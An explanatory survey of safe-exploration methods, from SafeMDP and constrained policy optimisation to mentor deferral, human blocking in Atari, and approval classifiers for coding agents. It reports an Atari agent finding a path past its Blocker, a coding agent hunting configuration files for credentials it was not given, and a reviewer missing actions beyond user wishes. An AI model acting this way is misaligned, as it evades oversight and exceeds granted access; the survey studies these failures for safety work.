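Turchetta and colleagues compared SafeMDP with random driving and with versions of SafeMDP that each lacked one part. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe move.

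| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Full SafeMDP | No unsafe move; explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| No preference for moves that certify new ones | No unsafe move; explored only a small part of the area |
| No requirement of a way back | Soon reached a place with no safe route to its next target |
| No limit on slope | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random driving | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

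The comparison is good evidence that the rover needed both the slope limit and the way back. But it covered only one stretch of terrain, so it provides little evidence of how often each version would fail elsewhere.

Turchetta and colleagues also proved that, with a probability the designer can choose, SafeMDP never makes an unsafe move and eventually explores everything it could safely certify. But the experiment didn't use the settings the proof requires. In the proof, each margin of error includes a factor that grows with the number of measurements. For a 5% chance of failure, the margin after 525 measurements would be hundreds of standard deviations, and a rover with margins that wide could hardly certify any move. The researchers instead fixed β, which controls the margin, at 2, giving a margin of at most two standard deviations. They also had to tune the model to get both safety and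 useful exploration, and a real rover might be damaged before anyone found the right tuning.

### When an assumption is wrong

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured the risk of this shortcut in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a smooth random function that served as the safety score. With β fixed at 2, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. When they calculated the margin properly for a 1% chance of failure, SafeOpt didn't try an unsafe setting in any run.

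The proper calculation requires an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, a measure of how much the function varies overall. When Fiedler and colleagues supplied a value of 2.5 instead of the true value of 10, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs violated the limit. They know of no way to derive this bound from what an engineer would realistically know. A very cautious guess can leave the algorithm unable to certify anything new as safe. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt had used a rule of thumb.

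Their alternative, LoSBO, needs only the Lipschitz constant and the largest possible measurement error E. After measuring a score y at x, it certifies x′ if

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

If the noise bound E and the bound L on how fast the score changes are both right, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting, whereas SafeOpt guarantees this only with high probability. With a measured score y = 5, E = 0.5, L = 1 and a safety threshold h = 2, LoSBO certifies every setting within 2.5 units as safe. But if the score can really change by 3 per unit, a certified setting 2 units away could have a score of −1.5. The agent can't find the right value of L by experiment first, because those experiments would have to be safe too.

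Safety and performance also depend on the starting set. If it contains an unsafe setting, the agent may do harm on its first step. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that if the set is correct but small, the agent may never find the best option. A broad unsafe region can also separate two safe ones, and the agent then remains in the one where it started. In the two-option example, if none of the permitted actions provides evidence about the untried option, the agent will never be allowed to try it.

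### A budget for expected harm

Some harms don't correspond to places an agent can avoid. A *constrained Markov decision process* gives each step a cost as well as a reward, and the best policy π is the one that

maximises J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

J is the expected discounted total reward, J_C is the expected discounted total cost, and d is the budget.

Because the limit applies to an average, it can permit individual disasters. Suppose trying the new option has a 5% chance of causing a harm of 1, and the agent can try it only on the first step. The expected harm is 0.05, but a limit of 0.04 doesn't rule out the trial, because the agent can stay within the limit by trying the option with 80% probability. Discounting weakens the limit further. At γ = 0.95, a harm of 1 that is certain to happen in 60 steps counts as less than 0.05.

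The designer also has to measure the harm. If an untested action causes damage that nobody thought to include, that damage doesn't count against the budget, so the budget doesn't restrict the action. Reachability constraints have a similar gap, since an agent can cause serious harm to others and still be able to return to its starting state.

A common way to enforce a budget is to subtract a penalty λ × cost from the reward and adjust λ during training:

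new λ = the larger of λ + α(J_C(π) − d) and 0

Here α sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so this method can ensure that the policy is within the limit only at the end of training. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) designed *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) to keep the policy close to the limit throughout training. At each update, CPO estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then makes the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit.

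Predictions can be wrong, so Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the cost after an update:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1−γ)²

In this formula, δ limits how far one update can move the policy, and ε is the largest change in expected cost from letting the new policy choose one action in any one state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is 1,400ε. If an unsafe state costs 1 per step, an agent that is always in one has a total discounted cost of 100. Once ε exceeds about 0.07, the extra term alone is larger than that, so the bound guarantees nothing. The better evidence for CPO comes from experiments.

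In one task, simulated robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle but incurred costs for leaving a narrower safe zone. CPO kept costs close to the limit, while the method with an adjustable penalty repeatedly went above or below it. With a four-legged robot, the adjustable penalty kept costs roughly within the limit until about the 350th update. The robot then learned to run, and its costs rose faster than the penalty could. Fixed penalties did worse on the same task. A penalty of 1 per unit of cost left the robot with very high costs, and a penalty of 5 kept it from learning to earn any reward.

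### Violations during training

A trained system may respect a limit that it broke many times while learning. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore reserves the term "safe exploration" for methods that keep every intermediate policy safe as well as the final one. Stopping the agent just before it enters a forbidden state isn't enough, because by then it may be unable to avoid that state, like a car moving too fast to brake before it hits a wall.

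OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks released in 2019, drew attention to this problem by measuring harm over all of training. Tests on *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, show that the problem persists. CRAX measures how far a method exceeds the safety limit on average during training. In a task where a humanoid robot must control its speed, every method met the limit at the end, but all except one had exceeded it earlier. The method P3O learned fastest on average over eight tasks but had the worst violations on seven of them. With the humanoid, its average overshoot was larger than the limit itself.

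*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key factor in constraint violations during training. An agent that looks for low-cost actions tends to select those whose cost it has estimated too low. The paper's method stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds a cost for visiting similar ones. This reduced violations significantly without much loss of reward, but the agent has to encounter an unsafe state before the method can discourage it from visiting similar ones.

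Methods that use a model of the robot can do better. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports violations close to zero throughout training. In its hardest task, air hockey, the robot learned to move faster, which may have caused small violations because the model left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that first spends some episodes estimating how its environment works. The paper proves that, with high probability, the violation in each of those episodes stays below a fixed amount and every later policy is safe. This guarantee is weakest at the start, when exploration is most likely to do harm. The bound on the number of estimation episodes includes a term that grows as the square of the number of states times the fourth power of the episode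 length.

### Barred places become worth investigating

A constraint stops an agent from exploring a forbidden place directly, but it can give the agent a new reason to explore elsewhere. Suppose the agent in the two-option example already believes that the new option is harmless, but the rule requires evidence before a trial. A safety check takes one step, is sure to succeed and reveals nothing about the option's payoff. The check would be worthless without the rule, but under the rule, passing it allows a trial worth 1.1 one step later. At γ = 0.95, the agent will therefore give up as much as 1.045 in reward to make the check. Removing a curiosity reward wouldn't change this. If the agent can influence the result of the check, it also has an incentive to make the option look safe whether or not it is.

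SafeOpt and SafeMDP go further and treat finding more of the safe region as a goal in itself. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) gives its version of SafeOpt two aims, one of which is to expand the known safe region "as much as possible". In the terms used here, this is a curiosity reward for information about safety, built into the rule for choosing tests. If a designer deleted the curiosity term from the reward function but kept this rule, the agent would still map the whole boundary of its safe region.

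Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) removed this extra exploration in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. Their algorithm, GoOSE, works alongside an ordinary planner that ignores safety. If the planner proposes a destination that GoOSE has already certified as safe, the agent goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE sends the agent to take measurements from safe places that could help certify the destination or the route to it. If the evidence can't establish that the destination is safe, GoOSE rules it out and the planner proposes another.

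In 64 simulated journeys on Mars, using maps from 16 locations, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find its first safe route, and its exploration cost was 12.7% of SafeMDP's. The remaining exploration was instrumental, since the rover took measurements only to reach its destination safely.

This investigation can end, but each new goal beyond the certified region can start another round of measurements. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent visits the same destinations it would have visited if it had known the safe region from the start.

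A designer who also wants to prevent the measurements has to make the destination less attractive or penalize the measurements. In the two-option example, lowering γ to 0.85 turns the trial's advantage of 1.1 into a loss of about 0.23. The agent then has no reason to make the safety check, even if the check carries no penalty.

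## Letting a human mentor do the exploring

A safety constraint lets an agent explore only where it has some evidence about what is safe. An agent without such evidence has to get it by acting, and some actions may be fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that exploring enough to guarantee good performance eventually in any world will destroy or incapacitate an agent. Because cleverer exploration can't always solve this problem, they propose letting a mentor do the exploring.

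### A guarantee that requires trying everything

The guarantee is called *asymptotic optimality*. An agent has it if, in every world that a computer program could simulate, the gap between the best possible value and the value of its own policy shrinks to zero with probability 1. In a weaker form, only the average gap over time has to shrink to zero. Both forms compare the agent with the best policy from its present position, not from where it started, so an agent stuck in a trap where every action earns nothing counts as optimal.

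The theorem scales values so that 1 means the largest possible reward at every step forever. It assumes there is "No Heaven" in the true world, meaning the agent's value never approaches 1. The agent can still receive the largest reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't do so for most of its effective horizon.

An event is *accessible* if the agent keeps getting chances to cause it. More exactly, some kind of situation that a program could recognise must recur forever. There must also be a computable policy that the agent can follow from any such situation, for a fixed number of steps, to cause the event with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

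Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent is asymptotically optimal and the world contains no heaven, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Under the weaker form of optimality, an event that never happens may remain accessible, but only on a share of steps that tends to zero.

Suppose the agent has pressed a button 1,000 times with poor results and never presses it again. Now imagine another world that is identical except that the 1,001st press brings the largest reward forever. The agent never makes that press, so its experience is the same in both worlds. In the second world it passes up a value of 1 forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning holds for any number of presses, so an asymptotically optimal agent must press the button infinitely often. It also holds for any computable sequence of actions in any situation that keeps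 recurring. The dogmatic prior's trap world reverses the construction by making the untried action bring the lowest reward forever.

If a sequence of actions has at least probability ε of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1−ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, that chance is at most about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 attempts, and it approaches zero as attempts continue. The agent can survive only if it stops getting chances to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before none of its actions could destroy it. They note that even a pen gives a person the means to destroy themselves.

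The theorem applies equally to harm the agent might do to others, since the event can be anything. It doesn't establish how soon the event will happen.

### Which agents the theorem covers

Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents with some form of the guarantee. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts, during which they maximise expected information gain, the amount by which they expect their beliefs to change. This works like a temporary curiosity reward, and deleting it would leave a plain Bayesian planner. The third uses Thompson sampling, but it draws a model of the whole world instead of payout rates, and acts on each model for a while. It also keeps trying everything, even though it has no curiosity reward to delete. The danger comes from how much these agents explore, whatever their reason.

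A plain Bayesian planner such as AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 on every press after that. The agent assigns a probability of 50% to the date never coming and 25% to its having already come, with the rest spread over later dates.

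At γ = 0.9, always pressing the first button has a scaled value of 0.5. Trying the second button once, and staying with it only if it gives a reward, has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.59, so the agent has reason to explore. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to about 99%. Another attempt then has a value of at most 0.46, so the agent never presses the second button again, even if the date is step 1,000.

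A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen's forum post about the paper, asked why designers shouldn't settle for Bayesian planning. Cohen replied that the prior would then determine how much the agent explores. A Bayesian agent may balance learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing ensures that the balance is right.

Another reader objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they can do well without trying everything. Cohen answered that people are only fairly sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection still limits where the theorem applies in practice, because the proof requires the agent to do well even in a world where the 1,001st press brings endless reward. A designer willing to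 rule out such worlds can accept a weaker guarantee.

### Mentee's rule for handing over

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee with a weaker guarantee, which is to do at least as well as its mentor in the long run. Mentee has one set of beliefs about the world and another about the mentor's policy. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates its beliefs about the world from everything it has observed, and its beliefs about the mentor from the actions the mentor has chosen.
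2. For each possible burst length m, it calculates how much its beliefs would change, on average, if the mentor took control for m steps.
3. It converts these expected changes into a probability of deferring, which rises with the amount it expects to learn.
4. It defers with that probability, in which case the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, it takes the action that maximises expected reward under its present beliefs.

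The probability of deferring is

Σ over m ≥ 1, Σ over k from 0 to m−1, of [1 / (m²(m+1))] × min(1, η × G(m, k) / m).

G(m, k) is the information the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from a burst of m steps. Including these earlier estimates keeps the probability up during the rest of a burst that looked worthwhile at the start. The constant η sets how readily the agent defers. The weights 1/(m²(m+1)) add up to 1, so the probability never exceeds 1.

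In the two-option example with p = 0.1, learning whether the new option is good provides 0.47 bits of information on average. Suppose γ is 0.5, so the agent has no reason to try the new option itself, and suppose it is sure that the mentor would try it immediately. With η = 1, the agent defers to the mentor with probability 0.26 on the first step and up to 0.30 on later steps. After the mentor tries the option, the probability drops to about 0.04 on the next step and then shrinks towards zero.

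BoMAI uses a similar rule for whole episodes. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to get more reward than the agent would in its own worst case.

Cohen and colleagues proved two results about Mentee:

- With probability 1, the chance that it defers falls to zero.
- With probability 1, the value of its policy eventually matches or exceeds the value of the mentor's policy, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero.

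The proofs require Mentee's priors to include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and to have finite *entropy*, or total uncertainty. An agent that begins with 20 bits of uncertainty can't expect to gain more than 20 bits in its lifetime, so it can't expect more than 40 bursts that each provide half a bit. If the probability of deferring kept returning to some fixed level above zero, the expected information gains would add up without limit, which is impossible.

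The result about reward follows from this. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from its mentor, it can accurately predict what would happen if the mentor took over. It can also predict the results of its own policy accurately, because it has experience of following it. If the mentor's policy were clearly better, Mentee's predictions would reflect that, and it would switch to acting like the mentor.

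### A grid full of traps

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Reward dispensers were equally common but at least five moves from the start, and each gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The agents had a discount factor of 0.99 and planned six steps ahead.

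Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, the Thompson sampling agent and its own mentor. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7% of steps. It was slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor led it away, partly because of the shortcut it used for planning.

The result shows that Mentee can outperform a weak mentor, which we wouldn't expect from an agent that only imitates its mentor. Whether the mentor kept Mentee out of traps is less clear. Mentee's prior gave each unknown square a 25% chance of being a trap, so stepping onto one meant an expected loss of 7.5 at every later step, while a dispenser could add only 0.75 per step on average. Mentee's own planning therefore gave it a strong reason to avoid unknown squares, just as the AIXIjs agent stayed in its corner. The mentor may have mattered mainly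 for finding the dispensers. The researchers didn't compare Mentee with a plain Bayesian planner that had no mentor, which would have been useful.

### What Mentee still does for itself

Mentee still has a motive for instrumental exploration, because it is an ordinary Bayes-adaptive planner whenever it isn't deferring to the mentor. In the two-option example with γ = 0.95 and η = 1, Mentee lets the mentor take the first step 26% of the time and tries the new option itself the other 74%.

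Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee might destroy itself while exploiting, because it generalises badly. Even an agent that calculates correctly may choose a dangerous test if the possible reward is large enough. To leave all such tests to the mentor, a designer would also have to change how the agent plans. BoMAI does this with its short horizon and single world-model, and the pessimistic agent does it by considering the worst case.

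Mentee's deferral rule also rewards learning for its own sake, although the agent's reward function doesn't. The agent asks for help when it expects to learn a lot, whether or not the knowledge would be useful or the situation is dangerous. It could call the mentor to learn a fact with no bearing on reward, or to learn about the mentor's habits. Deleting a curiosity reward would not change this, just as it would not change SafeOpt's rule for choosing tests.

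A careless mentor can make this design unsafe. Suppose each action the mentor takes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the agent, and the agent defers to the mentor on 6.7% of 100,000 steps. The agent then has only about a 51% chance of not being ruined by the mentor's actions. The guarantee would still hold after a disaster, because it compares the agent's performance with what the mentor could achieve from the same ruined position.

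The mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues agree that a mentor who could recognise them all should block dangerous actions instead, since that would interfere less with the agent. But some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that people may never take them, and might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed them. Mentee's exploration benefits from the mentor's safe habits even when the mentor can't explain them.

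Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent addresses the danger that remains during exploitation, because it also hands over control when it expects a very low return. Its exploration follows a fixed schedule, so it doesn't need to calculate information gain. The expected number of steps with such a low expected return, over the agent's whole life, is at most

L/(1−γ) × ln(1/w),

where −L is the imagined worst reward and w is the prior probability of the true world. With L = 1,999, γ = 0.95 and w = 1%, the limit is about 184,000 steps. Ebtekar and Cohen also proved that the agent's total shortfall against the best of several mentors grows more slowly than time, at a rate close to T^(2/3). Like Mentee's guarantee, this compares them from wherever the agent has ended up.

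### Regret that counts past mistakes

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticise such comparisons because they don't count past disasters against the agent. Their example is a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no prior knowledge or help can't tell which is which. If it chooses wrongly, every later action is equally bad, so the agent counts as performing optimally from then on.

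Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same place and let each follow its own path. *Regret* is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. If the mentor reaches the good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent reaches the bad one, which gives 0, the agent's regret after T steps is T−1. To do well by this measure, the agent must bring both its average regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help down to zero as T grows.

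Kosoy obtained an earlier result of this kind in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). That agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take it there, so the mentor always tries the action first, whatever the agent's discount factor. The agent can eventually earn the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But the proof covers only a finite number of possible worlds, each with a finite number of states, and an agent in the real world may never see exactly the same state twice.

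An agent that meets only new states has to judge which earlier advice still applies. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar states. If the mentor chose an action in state x′, taking that action in x raises the risk of catastrophe by at most L × distance(x, x′) compared with the mentor's own choice in x. SafeOpt uses a similar assumption about how quickly safety can change, but their agent doesn't need to know L.

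Similarity alone isn't enough to keep an agent safe. Suppose an agent faces a million situations, each a random point on a line from 0 to 1. The line is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin flip determines the right action in each section. If L is 1, a wrong action can carry an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections, and in the others it is wrong half the time. It therefore makes at least about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, in the worst case, any agent whose share of questions falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows.

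The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm's total extra risk compared with the mentor then shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so the share of steps spent asking also falls to zero.

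### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also earn reward in a world with permanent consequences. At each step, its algorithm works as follows:

1. It predicts the mentor's action by combining the predictions of many candidate policies, giving more weight to those that have been right before.
2. It looks for an earlier situation within distance ε in which it asked for help because of unfamiliarity and the mentor took the predicted action.
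3. If it finds none, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action. It still asks a question at random from time to time, to keep improving the weights.

The random questions make mistakes rare, and the questions in unfamiliar situations limit the harm from each mistake. To prove that this produces high reward, Plaut and colleagues split regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. They showed that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe keeps both losses small.

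Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. When n is large, this is only slightly slower than T. Over a million steps, the algorithm schedules about 32,000 random questions if n is 1, 534,000 if n is 10 and 934,000 if n is 100. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of similarity, and choosing a suitable one can be difficult. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray may look alike, but they aren't similar in the required sense if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm.

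Unlike Mentee, this agent has no incentive to explore on its own. It never observes its rewards and learns only to predict what the mentor would do. In the two-option example, if the mentor always takes the known option, the agent learns to do the same, no matter how valuable it would be to try the other one. The drawback is that the agent is guaranteed only to come close to the mentor's performance, and it cannot discover from its own results that another action is better.

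All these guarantees depend on having a good mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI there. A mentor can also be too expensive to provide for every system. Plaut's work on agents that can abstain instead of asking for help shows how hard it is to do without one. An agent that always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have infinite expected regret. If every input is far from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to learn which inputs are worth acting on.

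## Asking a human to approve each risky action

A person who can recognise dangerous actions can block them instead of taking over from the agent. The agent chooses its own experiments, and the person permits or refuses each one. In the two-option example, trying the new option still has an advantage of 1.1, but the trial goes ahead only if the person approves it. Unlike approval under MONA, which is a reward, this approval decides whether an action happens. A refusal therefore stops the action whatever the agent's motive, and a larger curiosity bonus can't override it.

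### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested human blocking on agents that started with no knowledge of a game. Such an agent learns that an action is bad only by trying it or something similar, so a penalty can't prevent the first disaster. The researchers' method, which they call HIRL, works as follows:

1. A person watches every frame of the game, slowed down, and sees each action the agent proposes.
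2. If the action looks catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
3. The computer records every proposal and whether the person blocked it.
4. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers train a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block too much rather than too little.
5. The person leaves, and the Blocker checks every action while the agent trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

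Losing at an Atari game does no harm, so the researchers declared certain outcomes catastrophic. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | Outcome declared catastrophic | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| *Space Invaders* | Shooting the agent's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
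| *Road Runner* | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. The overseer identifies these actions by blocking them, so nobody had to write a formula for harm, as a designer must to set a budget for it.

For comparison, the researchers gave other agents the penalty without blocking their actions. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the catastrophes never stopped. In *Pong*, the agent kept forgetting how bad the forbidden zone was and relearned this only by entering it again. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

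The agent still attempted catastrophes when it always chose its top-rated action, so random exploration doesn't explain the attempts. They stopped only when the researchers also switched off learning. The Blocker prevented these attempts, but removing the agent's reasons to explore would not have.

The *Pong* Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it hadn't seen in training, including one the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is good evidence that blocking can work whatever the agent's motive, at least when the danger is easy to recognise.

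### How an agent got past the Blocker

*Road Runner* was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because this position looked unlike its training examples.

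The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, the figure in the table.

The agent didn't need to understand the Blocker to get past it, because it tried many things at random and training reinforced the one that worked. An agent that explores less would be less likely to find gaps in a Blocker, so reducing exploration by other means could make it more reliable.

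### How the human labour grows

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time C that a person must spend watching as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophic one. In *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

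Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and the researchers estimate that this would take at least a year.

Supervising a cautious agent in this way therefore takes a lot of human labour. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early on, while a person is there to block them. That would save labour, but a designer who wanted to limit exploration would have to encourage more of it at first.

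They also suggest calling the person only when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation, but the program that decides when to call would have to detect every new kind of danger. Later work on robots has moved in this direction. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning system decides when to interrupt a robot, what it should do instead and when to return control, while a person can still take over in an emergency.

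### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are language models that read files, run commands and change software for a user. They constantly explore to complete their tasks, for instance by running a program to see where it fails. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a less welcome case, in which an agent that lacked permission for part of its task began searching configuration files for other access credentials without asking the user.

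Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. The same post reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most requests were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

The later post describes an experiment that provides stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

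The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces approval requests, but even if the testers had caught far more of the dangerous commands, most would still have gone unblocked.

Many users also reduce the number of approval requests they see. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically. About 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, and another 5% had approved every command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users of its coding agent, Codex, can approve an action once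 or approve that type of action for the whole session. Users who approve it for the session permit later actions without knowing what they will be.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. This can work well if a mistake is easy to undo, but an interruption may come too late to stop a deletion.

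The same study found that in other software that uses Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Complex tasks probably require more investigation, so agents seem to get less human oversight when they explore more.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of single commands. Some of the plan rejections must be about taste or efficiency, but the difference suggests that people judge better when they see a few large decisions than hundreds of small ones.

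### Replacing the person with a second model

Both companies have responded by handing most approvals to another language model. Unlike the Atari Blocker, such a model can follow written rules, so nobody has to label thousands of examples for each task. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Actions fall into three groups:

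- File reads, text searches and other actions that can't change anything go ahead without a check.
- So do changes to files inside the user's project.
- For everything else, including shell commands and web requests, a classifier decides whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

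The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to the testers. The testers blocked only six commands that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. The classifier did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

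Even an 89% catch rate gives limited protection against an agent that keeps trying. If an agent proposed ten dangerous actions and the classifier's errors were independent, the classifier would stop all ten only about 31% of the time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

OpenAI introduced a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions. Codex takes 9,280 of them without review inside a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approves 713 of these and refuses seven. After four of the refusals, Codex finds a safer way to continue, so the user has to answer only three times.

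The actions that nobody reviews matter most for exploration. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists file reads and searches as needing no approval, even when a person reviews other actions, and Codex can read files freely by default. An agent can therefore learn a lot before anyone sees a request. Skipping approval is reasonable if reading is harmless, but a file may contain a password or private information, and the first check comes only when the agent tries to use what it has found. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could also act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would never see it.

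### Sign-off in automated laboratories

Laboratories have a stronger reason to ask for approval first, because an experiment can damage equipment or injure someone. But asking every time is less practical when a machine can run experiments all night. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) address this in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* by asking a person to approve the limits of a whole series of experiments.

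In one study, a language model agent had to find which of 28 chemical mixtures produced the most of a certain dye. People had already prepared the mixtures, and the agent chose the order in which an instrument measured them. The agent first drafted a set of limits, including the goal, the method, the samples it could use and the maximum number of measurements. A researcher approved these limits and separately switched on the agent's access to the instrument. The agent then worked for up to eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

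Software checked each request against the limits. It refused or postponed 12 of the agent's 465 actions, mostly because the agent had repeated a request or the instrument was busy. In one case, the agent tried to make a measurement before the researcher had given it access. The agent responded by posting a request for the researcher to review.

The limits had gaps. The 11 measurements the agent made before the researcher approved the series didn't count towards the maximum. About 20 minutes after approval, the researcher asked for every sample and raised the maximum from 20 to 30. The software had no way to amend approved limits, so the change went straight into the records and bypassed the approval step. Liu and colleagues also point out that the checks don't cover chemical hazards.

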